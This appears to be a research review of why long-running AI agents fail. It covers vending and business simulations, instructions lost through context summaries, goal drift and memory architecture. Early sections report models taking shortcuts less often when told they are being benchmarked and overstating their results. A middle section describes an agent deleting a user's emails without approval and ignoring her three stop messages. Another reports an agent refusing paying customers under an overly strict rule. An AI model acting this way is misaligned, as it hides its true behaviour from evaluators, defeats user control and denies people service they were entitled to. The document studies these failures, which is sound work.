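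The faults that Andon Labs describes in newer models are mostly different, such as lying to suppliers and refusing refunds. Claude Fable 5.2 had another problem. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, it recognised the test, remembered the paper about it, and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the setup. It placed only small orders, so it couldn't get wholesale prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It finished the year in twelfth place with $9,628. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of this result, and that weak bargaining and poor memory also contributed.

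### Doing little and claiming too much

A cautious model also won another of Andon Labs' tests, in December 2026. Three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours, and all 15 businesses lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent little on advertising, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away paying customers because it interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203.

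According to Andon Labs, Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. Judged by profit, this was a good choice, since more active agents lost more. However, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists losses ranging from $18 to $254 across Astra's five businesses. Whether Astra's inactivity counts as abandonment depends on the owner's goal. An owner who wanted to limit losses over three days would approve, but one who wanted to find out whether the business could work would have learned very little.

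For technical tasks, the most worrying recent evidence is that agents sometimes misreport their work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models in programming environments designed to tempt them into taking shortcuts. Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In some runs, however, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers used in its code, and the difference affected what the program did. peralice tentatively thinks Fable 5.2 overstates its results about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

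In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7% when an added line told it that it was in a benchmark measuring its behavior. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Tests may therefore underestimate how often the newest models take shortcuts in ordinary use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models did ordinary office work to the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. That standard covers quality in general, so the result doesn't show how much of the work was unfinished.

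METR's count of premature abandonment combined agents that stopped midway with agents that submitted work without checking it, and these two failures now seem to be changing at different rates. Leading models have become much less likely to quit a task. Sonnet 4.5's habit of wrapping up early has disappeared, and there were no collapsed runs on *Vending-Bench 2*. The evidence that false completion has fallen is much weaker. False completion is also harder to spot than an agent closing its business, because a record button that records nothing may go unnoticed until someone tries to use it.

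## Losing sight of the goal

In goal loss, an agent stops pursuing its goal or obeying a standing instruction. This differs from delivering a record button that does nothing, since an agent that does so may still be able to state exactly what it was supposed to build.

An agent can lose sight of its goal in four ways. A summary can leave the goal out. The agent can mark the goal as done when it isn't. A nearer subgoal can displace it, as when an agent keeps training its creatures long after they are strong enough for the battle it was preparing for. Messages from the environment can also pull the agent towards a different goal. A harness can guarantee that the goal stays in the context, but this fully solves only the first problem.

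### Surviving hundreds of summaries

Suppose an instruction appears once, at the start of a run, and each summary keeps it with probability r. Once a summary has dropped it, later summaries can't bring it back. The chance that it survives n summaries is then:

P(n) = rⁿ

| Chance of surviving one summary | After 30 summaries | After 100 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
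| 0.99 | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 97% | 90% | 74% |

A summariser that keeps the instruction 99% of the time will therefore almost certainly lose it within 300 summaries. The hobbyist's FireRed harness summarises every 20 turns, so it would reach 300 summaries in only 6,000 turns. Gemini's first completed run of Pokémon Blue was long enough for about 1,000 summaries.

The formula assumes that an instruction's chance of surviving the next summary is always r, however many summaries it has already survived. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is too simple. The researchers had agents rebuild existing command-line programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet and write an original implementation. The rules appeared only in the first message, and each summary replaced everything before it.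 A judge model then checked which rules each summary still stated.

The first summary in a run left out an average of 0.92 rules out of the three, so about 69% survived. About 36% survived to the tenth summary and 12% to the thirtieth. If every summary had kept only 69% of the remaining rules, 3% would have survived to the tenth.

One reason is that the models differed greatly.

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
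|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Averaging r, the chance that an instruction survives each summary, across a mixed group of agents underestimates how many instructions survive many summaries. Suppose r is 0.9 for half of the agents and 0.999 for the other half. If every agent had the average r of about 0.95, practically no instruction would survive 300 summaries. In the mixed group, 37% would, nearly all of them in the more reliable half.

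GPT-5.4 dropped fewer rules than the older GPT-5.3-Codex, which suggests that newer models write better summaries. Comparing the GPT models with Opus 4.6 isn't entirely fair, because Opus 4.6 ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the GPT models ran at medium. The GPT models also filled their context faster and so wrote more summaries per run, and later summaries have lost more. But both GPT models dropped more than one rule on average in their first summary, so the number of summaries can't explain the whole gap.

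### Why rules disappear before goals

The agents were much less likely to lose track of the main goal than of the rules, because they could reread their own files and see what they were building. Forcing the agents to summarize earlier, at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000, did not measurably change the task scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38.

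An agent can't recover a forgotten rule against using the internet by rereading its files, because the rule leaves no trace there. The prompt for writing summaries included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, but the models dropped them anyway. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it doesn't need the rule for that.

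The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a summary. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost only 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much lower retention in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into long conversations, and the summarising methods they tested kept 17% of them on average. Two of these methods don't use a language model to write a summary, and they kept almost none. Most of the others used fairly small open-weight models. Many of the conversations were separate sessions on similar topics joined together, so they may not be typical of one long task.

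No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 instructions that occurred naturally in software projects. That is still far below the 81% kept in the real coding sessions, which used a different harness and different models. Evidently, no single value of r applies to all agents.

Summaries also retain instructions less often when they cover more material. On one set of agent logs, retention reached about 90% when the summary covered 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the input grew to 100,000. Calling an instruction important raised retention, in one case from 9% to 22%. Repeating it also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

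### An instruction lost from an inbox

In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting Summer Yue's emails in bulk, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta according to Fortune (2026), was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. By her account, reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the context, and she reports that the summary left out the instruction.

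Yue told the agent three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. The lost instruction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued, because she sent those messages after the summary. The harness may not have passed them to the model while it was working, or the model may have ignored them; her account doesn't show which.

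The original cause is also uncertain. Someone suggested to Yue that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed one.

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without permission before the summary. After the summary and a message to continue that didn't authorise deletion, it deleted email without permission in 30 sessions.

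The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary still included the instruction (8%). The sessions used just 20 random seeds, each with five versions of the message, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent trials would. Still, the difference is large and fits Yue's explanation.

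Agents don't always break a rule after losing it, and they also break rules they still have. In the program-rebuilding runs, agents that cheated had started before the first summary, when all three rules were still in the context. Salle and colleagues point out that the cheating may even have caused the agents to leave rules out of their summaries, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down again.

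### Restating the goal at every step

A harness can prevent this loss by keeping the original instruction outside the summary and adding it to the model's input at every step. The instruction then always survives, so r = 1 and rⁿ = 1 however long the run lasts.

*RECAP* (2026), which trains agents to work with summaries, uses such a design. After each summary, the harness keeps the original task prompt, adds the summary as a new message, appends the agent's latest action and its result, and discards everything else. A bad summary can still lose the agent's progress but not the task itself.

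An instruction is completely safe only in the system prompt, which the agent can't edit. Notes offer weaker protection. In the harness from *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the agent's notes appear in full at every turn, so summarization doesn't alter them. But the agent can change its notes only by overwriting all of them. An instruction that exists only there can be lost in any rewrite, so the same calculation applies, with n as the number of rewrites.

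Yue's instruction came from a user during a conversation, so the harness also needs a way to find such instructions. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages and add each standing instruction to a separate list. The list captured more than 90% of the instructions in all three settings. They then asked a model to choose between two responses. It chose the one that followed the instruction about 54% of the time when given only the summary, and 93–96% of the time when also given the list. The harness also needs to remove instructions from the list when the user withdraws them, or the agent will keep waiting for permission it already has.

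Agents sometimes break instructions that are still in their context. When Wang and colleagues restated the email rule immediately after the summary, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions. Better summaries and restated instructions have made it much easier to keep an agent from forgetting its goal, but preventing the remaining failures in that test would require a model that follows the instructions in its context.

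### A cave marked as crossed

In its third run on the Pokémon stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost track of a goal in Mt. Moon despite having a new memory system, with short-term and long-term text files that it could edit, store and archive. A viewer quoted in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* thought that the system improved its navigation. But after losing a battle, Claude wrongly decided that it had crossed the cave and deleted its notes on the route.

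Claude's mistake was to accept the goal as finished without checking, for instance, that it had reached the next city. Deleting the notes would have been reasonable if the goal had been finished. Instead, it made the mistake much worse, because even after Claude realised that it wasn't across, it had to find its way through the cave again. Moving the notes to an archive would have limited the damage.

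Restating the overall goal wouldn't have helped much. The goal "finish the game" applies whether or not the agent has crossed Mt. Moon, so it doesn't conflict with a false note that the agent has crossed it. The harness could also restate "cross Mt. Moon", but the agent would then have to decide whether to trust that instruction or its own list of achievements.

Summaries can create the same problem by mixing plans with facts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that a model may write a plan into its summary and later be unable to tell it from a fact established by the environment. An agent that reads "Mt. Moon: take the east ladder, then continue from Cerulean City" in its summary 500 steps later could easily conclude that it is already in Cerulean City. In a survey of 29 summarising prompts from widely used agent systems, most asked for decisions and next steps, which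 invites such statements.

The proposed remedy is to check each new summary against the full history before the harness discards that history, and to remove any entries the history doesn't support. This could catch a false "crossed Mt. Moon" if no screen had shown the city on the other side. It would fail if the agent's own mistaken statement counted as support.

Nobody has measured what share of their goals agents wrongly mark as complete, so it's hard to say whether newer models do this less. Coding agents from 2025 also marked features as complete without testing them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet deleted useful notes, and Opus 4.6 still did so, removing its description of the boulder switches while tidying its files. This is probably the kind of goal loss with the weakest evidence of improvement.

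### Nearer goals that take over

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had trouble pursuing two goals at once. The same viewer noticed that it could either train its creatures or move forward, depending on its current goal, but couldn't do both together as people do. It would fight half-heartedly while its team was healthy, then give up on training as soon as the team was moderately hurt. Nor could it decide, while trying to move forward, that its team was too weak to get through and that it should train and leave instead.

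Claude Opus 4.5 still concentrated on one short-term goal at a time. This was part of the reason it had to go back to the Safari Zone for the gold teeth, which it needed to trade for Strength, the move that pushes the boulders in Victory Road. It had left the teeth there partly because it wrongly believed that items on the ground were worthless, but an agent that had kept Strength in mind as a later requirement would have had a reason to pick them up.

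After finishing the mansion on Cinnabar Island, Opus 4.5 realised that it had to go back for the teeth, which it found quickly using its notes. Viewers thought that a chain of requirements like this would have permanently stopped many earlier models. Opus 4.5 planned ahead no better than before in this instance, but it kept track of the larger goal long enough to notice what was missing.

Anthropic compared two models' notes after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and had used its memory as a transcript of what characters in the game said. It wrote in one file that Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillars but only Weedle is poisonous, and it called this information crucial.

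By the same step, Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges and had sorted its files into directories. In its file of lessons, it had written that one wall was solid along its whole length, that different entrances to a maze of spinning tiles lead to different places, and that it should throw away unneeded items before entering a dungeon because the bag holds only 20. The agent can learn from each note what to do or what not to try again.

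These samples contain facts and tactics, not goals, so they are only indirect evidence that Opus 4.6 keeps its goals better, though short, organised notes do make an unfinished task easier to find. Anthropic also reports that on BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for hard-to-find answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large its budget for continuing from summaries of its earlier work. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Some of that improvement must come from better searching, but Sonnet 4.5 may have gained nothing from a larger budget because its summaries left out what it had found.

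A simulated investment firm provides a cleaner test of displacement. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had an agent manage the firm's shares. They told it to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but first to maximise profit until the firm reached a set size. The agent then had to notice that the firm had reached that size, start buying low-emission shares and sell the others. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

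The researchers measured drift by comparing the agent's investments in the test with those it made in a run where it had only the original goal. If it put 80% of its available money into low-emission shares in that run and 60% in the test, its drift score was 0.2. They scored its failure to sell old shares separately.

In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of just 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right shares but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones as the temporary phase lengthened. All the models were worse at undoing the results of the old goal than at acting on the new one.

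The original goal stayed in the context throughout, so the agents can't have lost it through a summary. Distance from the instruction doesn't seem to have been the main cause, because drift was much lower in almost every case when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift rose with the number of these replies. Arike and colleagues conclude that models tend to continue the pattern of behaviour in their context, but they call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

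*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reversed the roles, making low emissions the temporary goal and profit the lasting one. Newer models usually identified when the temporary goal had ended. After 32 steps of the temporary goal, most of them drifted little, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't fully return to making a profit. Sonnet 4.5's result can't be compared directly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, because the goals, prompts and scoring all differed. The newer models clearly improved on GPT-4o mini, though some still failed to pursue the right goal after identifying it.

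### Pressure and bad examples

Arike and colleagues also tested how agents respond to messages that give them reasons to act against their goal. An agent told to maximise profit received emails from stakeholders who were worried about pollution, while one told to minimise emissions read that competitors were earning more. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change the goal. They worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, for example with the claim that higher returns would help pension funds.

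Every model drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Agents told to maximise profit had drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions had scores from 0.25 to 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored above 0.9 on the profit goal, so the stronger models weren't safer. But drift almost disappeared when the prompt described profit as the "one and only goal" and instructed the agent to ignore emissions completely. Much of the original drift may therefore have come from an unclear instruction, since a portfolio manager might reasonably think that stakeholders who object to pollution have a say.

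Menon and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with seven newer model configurations and an even more explicit prompt. Apart from small fluctuations, none of the seven drifted over 30 steps, while GPT-4o mini still did. Because the prompt was so explicit, the test doesn't show how the newer models would handle a vague one.

The newer models were much less reliable when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave each model the history of a GPT-4o mini run that had gone wrong, then had the model continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, generally identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. When the inherited history included a 32-step temporary goal, only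 GPT-5.1 did so. The others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares, much as Haiku had.

This resembles the arithmetic result, in which a history full of planted errors made further errors more likely. It matters for long runs because a harness may hand work from a cheap model to a stronger one, which then receives the correct goal along with a long record of another agent ignoring it.

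An agent's own history can have the same effect. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps without announcing this in the conversation. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one, but Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason first. Messages from the environment after the change contained arguments against the new goal, so they may have contributed to these failures along with the history.

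The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while deaths and messages from the administration pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most newer models resisted this pressure, and nearly all returned to the assigned goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini. This task may have been easier because sorting a queue is simpler than rebalancing a portfolio. A low drift score shows only that an agent kept to its assigned goal, and many people would prefer an agent that drifted in this case.

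Models have become much better at resisting direct pressure since 2024, at least when the instruction is clear. The evidence on inherited behaviour is less encouraging, but the newest models in these tests date from late 2025, and each run lasted only a few dozen steps.

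## Whether the remaining failures come from the architecture

Many of the hardest failures to remove involve memory. Agents leave instructions out of summaries, delete useful notes and trust false ones. Some observers therefore blame the architecture and expect these failures to continue however capable the models become.

### Lost facts and missing skills

The argument rests on three features of the design: fixed weights, a limited context window, and notes and summaries that hold less than the material they replace. An agent will eventually need something that was once in its context but that it didn't write down, and a more capable model in the same position wouldn't have it either.

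An agent can lose facts this way, such as which switch opens the east door. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has seen 1,000 details, has room in its notes for 100, and will later need one. If nothing indicates which one, even a smarter agent has only a 10% chance of having kept it. If the agent can narrow the candidates to 200, the chance rises to 50%. If it knows that only 80 could matter, it can keep them all. The design therefore sets a firm limit only where nobody could have predicted what the agent would need.

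Even then, the agent can often find the fact again. The gold teeth that Claude Opus 4.5 ignored were still on the ground in the Safari Zone when it returned. A harness can also keep a complete log of the run for the agent to search.

The argument is stronger for skills. People get better at a game by playing it, in ways they can't fully describe. An agent with fixed weights is no better at steering or recognising objects on its 100,000th step than on its first, unless something in its context helps.

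### Living by notes

In December 2025, a viewer of the Claude stream compared Opus 4.5 to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories and constantly writes notes to keep track of life. The viewer had seen one false note ruin days of play, and had seen good notes lead to play close to a human's. The viewer thought future Claude models would probably have the same limitation unless someone found a better way to handle memory. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the same comparison. A model has vast knowledge in its weights and room for hundreds of pages in its context, but nothing moves from the context into the weights.

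Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument about skills in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He asks the reader to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends that student away and writes detailed instructions for the next, who has to play from the instructions alone. No student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became. Patel argues that this is the only way users can teach language models.

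Patel saw a milder example when he wrote an essay with a model. Its first suggestions were bad, but they improved after he rewrote a paragraph and showed the model the result. The improvement disappeared when the session ended. Patel calls the missing ability continual learning, meaning that a system keeps improving at its work through experience.

In another of his examples, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes undid an optimisation that had taken a lot of work, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it. A better summary would have prevented this, but the saxophone students would still fail even with perfect notes.

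In a reply accompanying the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing what went well and adjusting. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people and learn less from each example, but he considers these differences of degree. He also notes that AI programmers in 2025 couldn't match people given three hours for a task, usually because they got confused or worked poorly as agents. A lack of learning on the job can't explain much of a failure that occurs within three hours. In a second reply, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, agreed that continual learning was missing but expected it sooner, giving even odds that it would arrive by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032.

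Researchers at Anthropic were even more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that continual learning may be easier than it seems, and the researcher Sholto Douglas as predicting a satisfying solution in 2026.

### How Patel revised the argument

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicted that continual learning would arrive gradually, with a first version in 2026 and human-level ability five to ten years later. He found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build a system that had it.

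By June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he had recast the problem as one of sample efficiency, meaning how much data a system needs to become competent. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as much.

Patel also argues that larger models won't close this gap. He uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its number of weights, W, and its number of training tokens, D:

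error = E + A ÷ W^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computing power optimally between model size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error. D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. That reduction is very small compared with a gap of at least 50,000.

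This calculation is about training, when the weights do change. It doesn't show whether a larger model would write better notes or use its context better during a run, so it is stronger evidence for Patel's claim about learning than for any claim about long-running agents.

Patel changed his forecast considerably in November 2026. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* explains that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, mainly because models have become so good at problems with checkable answers, which include much of AI research. This reverses his earlier view of automated researchers. But eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still maintained that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He says GPT-6 can solve famous problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor. His new forecast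 is compatible with the present design having this limitation, because he expects AI researchers, increasingly automated ones, to overcome it.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

A persistent failure could come from the architecture, a general lack of capability, missing training in a particular skill, or the harness. Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change only one thing.

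| Explanation | Newer model | Larger model, same training | Training in the skill, same size | Different memory system, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Failure rate falls, then levels off above zero | Same | Same | Large drop, but only if the new system removes the limit |
| General capability | Falls along with most other failures | Falls | Falls slightly | Little change |
| Missing training | Falls if developers trained for it | Little change | Large drop | Little change |
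| Harness | Little change | Little change | Little change | Large drop, even with ordinary notes and summaries |

Failures caused by the architecture are easy to confuse with failures caused by the harness because both involve memory. If a better prompt for writing summaries fixes a failure, the harness caused it, because the agent still has fixed weights, a limited context and notes. The architecture is the cause if no arrangement of notes and summaries fixes the failure but a different kind of memory does.

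Several experiments from earlier sections fit one row of this table fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of wrapping up its work early disappeared when Opus 4.5 replaced it in the same harness, which leaves capability or training as the cause. Scout, a small model trained on labelled runs, found agents' first mistakes better than much larger models, so training mattered more than size. Keeping users' instructions in a separate list made an unchanged model much more likely to choose the right response, which points to the harness. UltraHorizon distinguishes agents locked into their history from agents lacking a skill, but this distinction doesn't line up with these explanations, since training could reduce either problem.

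*When Memories Get Good* gives a small example that points to capability or training rather than architecture. Claude and Kimi K2.5, which have the same kind of memory, each received an irrelevant note about apples at the start of the context. Claude ignored the note, while Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it.

Most comparisons make it harder to separate the model's effect from that of the software around it. In late 2025, GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal in 9,454 steps, with a minimap and prompts that made it explore each area thoroughly before doing anything else. Opus 4.5 had by then taken about 49,000 steps in Pokémon Red, a shorter game, and was far from finished. Viewers credited much of the difference to the minimap and prompts, but the models differed too. Across the 27 papers that Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed, extra software around the model did not consistently make agents more reliable.

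### HORIZON

HORIZON, a benchmark released in April 2026, was designed to test how failures change as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs in four domains: websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They conclude that more powerful models alone are unlikely to fix the main causes of failure in long tasks.

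They measured a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it, so a simple task still counts as short if an agent wastes 50 actions on it. Finding and buying headphones for less than $200, for example, takes at least eight actions. They lengthened tasks by adding steps the agent couldn't skip, such as a permission check, or by joining several independent tasks together. For websites and operating systems, they started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved.

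Success usually held up or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. Web agents broke down after the researchers joined only a few tasks together, while agents working with databases and operating systems lasted longer. With the robot arms, GPT-5 models succeeded in 93% of the shortest tasks, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%.

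Errors accumulating at a constant rate can't explain a drop this steep. The robot tasks had at most five levels, according to the website for *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. An agent with a 93% chance of completing each stage would still complete all five about 70% of the time. The later stages must have been harder, or combining the stages must have created new difficulties.

The robot tasks showed the steepest decline in the benchmark, and memory loss can't explain it either. The model received the positions of the objects and wrote its whole plan before the arms moved. It therefore had no long history to summarise and no notes to misread, which are the conditions the architectural argument depends on.

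The researchers sorted failures into seven categories:

| Category | Example from the paper |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails because of a permission error, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
| Instruction | The agent puts a block in a matching bowl, although the task specified a mismatching one |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a database backup before the transfer is complete |
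| History error accumulation | An early table omits a filter, and every later analysis uses that table |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table has a column for the creation date |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent filters for new products, then buys a renewed one |
| Memory limitation | Earlier figures drop out of the context while the agent scrolls |

The first four categories made up 72.5% of failures. Wang and colleagues attribute the other 27.5%, which includes catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions, to limitations in agent design. But in their examples of catastrophic forgetting, the agent ignored an instruction that was still in its context. False assumptions don't require any loss of memory either. If the labels are right, the loss of information from the context directly caused well under 27.5% of the failures.

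A model assigned the labels, and the researchers checked its labels on 40 runs. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.84 between the model and a human annotator and 0.61 between two human experts. According to the website, the model chose one main failure per run, although a run can contain several, so the shares are approximate.

It can be unclear whether the harness or the model caused a failure. In one web run, the agent added a laundry detergent to a wish list, wrote that it had done so and opened the page of past orders. One step later, it wrote that it still needed to add a detergent. Either the harness had dropped the previous step from the model's input, or the model overlooked it. The context window's size wasn't the problem, since a single step fits in any window.

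Wang and colleagues also conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. Their main breakdown divides failures by domain and combines all task lengths, so it can't confirm this. Some of the increase in memory failures also follows from how they are defined. An agent can't lose information by exceeding its context window until it has a long history, so failures from memory limitation must be near zero on short tasks with any model.

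The evidence about scaling is weaker still. Only GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were tested in all four domains. They come from different companies and differ in training as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. Two success rates near zero are bound to be close together, so the narrower gap between the models on the longest tasks in three domains doesn't show that capability stops mattering there. The robot results are consistent with nine tasks attempted three times each. If so, one model succeeded in two of 27 attempts at the greatest length and the other in one.

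HORIZON shows that these 2025 models did much worse as tasks grew, often within a few dozen steps. Supporting a claim about scaling would require testing several sizes and generations from one model family on the same tasks and measuring the rate of each kind of failure per opportunity.

### Progress with fixed weights

Successive Claude models went from earning three badges in Pokémon Red to finishing the game, and Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed from screenshots. Their weights didn't change during a run. This refutes the strongest version of the architectural argument, that an agent relying on its notes can't complete a task this long.

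The viewers' descriptions also suggest that much of the agent's apparent forgetting came from poor use of the memory it already had, and that this use improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed little sign of remembering anything more than a few messages old, even when it was still in the context. It wrote notes diligently but seldom seemed to read them. Opus 4.5 referred to events from the past 15 minutes or so, and could usually repeat a route once it had written it down.

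The same trend appears outside games. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By the time of the report, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

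Longer time horizons don't show that every kind of failure has become rarer. Suppose that fatal errors of two kinds occur at constant rates of a and b per hour of human work. The time horizon is then:

T = 0.693 ÷ (a + b)

Here is an example with invented rates, in which a covers misread screens and wrong commands, and b covers lost goals.

| | a | b | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1.1 hours |
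| Newer model | 0.005 | 0.02 | 28 hours |

The time horizon grows 25-fold even though the agent loses its goal just as often as before. Because other fatal errors become rarer, lost goals rise from 3% of fatal errors to 80%.

But a failure rate can't stay constant forever while the horizon keeps growing. With b at 0.02, the horizon could never exceed about 35 hours, even if all other errors disappeared. A horizon of 100 hours would require the rates to add up to less than 0.007, so b would have to fall by about two-thirds. As the horizon grows, the maximum possible rate falls for every kind of fatal error that the tasks can reveal.

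That last condition matters because software work is recorded in files, which an agent can reread after its context is summarized. A task that takes a person 27 hours may also take a model far fewer steps than a game of Pokémon. METR's results are good evidence against a fixed limit in that kind of work, but weaker evidence against one when an agent has to remember the layout of a mansion or a rule that isn't recorded in any file.

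### Longer context, notes and weight updates

The most direct way to test the architectural explanation is to change the memory system while keeping the model and task the same. Some experiments have compared context with notes in this way, and neither was consistently better.

Keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, instead of only its moves and brief notes, nearly tripled its score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. GLM-4.5, by contrast, used extra steps better when the harness cleared its history and had it reread its notes. The value of a memory system also depends on the model. In the test by La Malfa and colleagues, a stored map of the building helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 a lot and Gemini 4 Argon hardly at all. An experimenter who tested only Sonnet might have attributed its loss to the context window, even though Gemini mostly avoided that loss with the same design.

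A much larger context window could prevent many cases of forgetting. By one estimate, a person reads or thinks roughly 40,000 tokens of language a day. That adds up to 1.2 million tokens in a month, slightly more than a one-million-token window holds, and about 44 million in three years. A model that used such a long context well might learn a job without changing its weights.

Long game runs need more context. At 200 image tokens per screenshot, the 230,000 steps of Opus 4.5's run would produce 46 million tokens from the images alone. Even when everything fits in context, the model may not use it. For example, o3 stuck to its own misreadings for hundreds of actions.

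Updating the weights during use would remove the design's most distinctive limitation, but it creates other problems. In September 2026, the researchers John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill discussed these problems on Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. The Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻 reported their remarks in 张's article *我们距离RSI还有多远？*.

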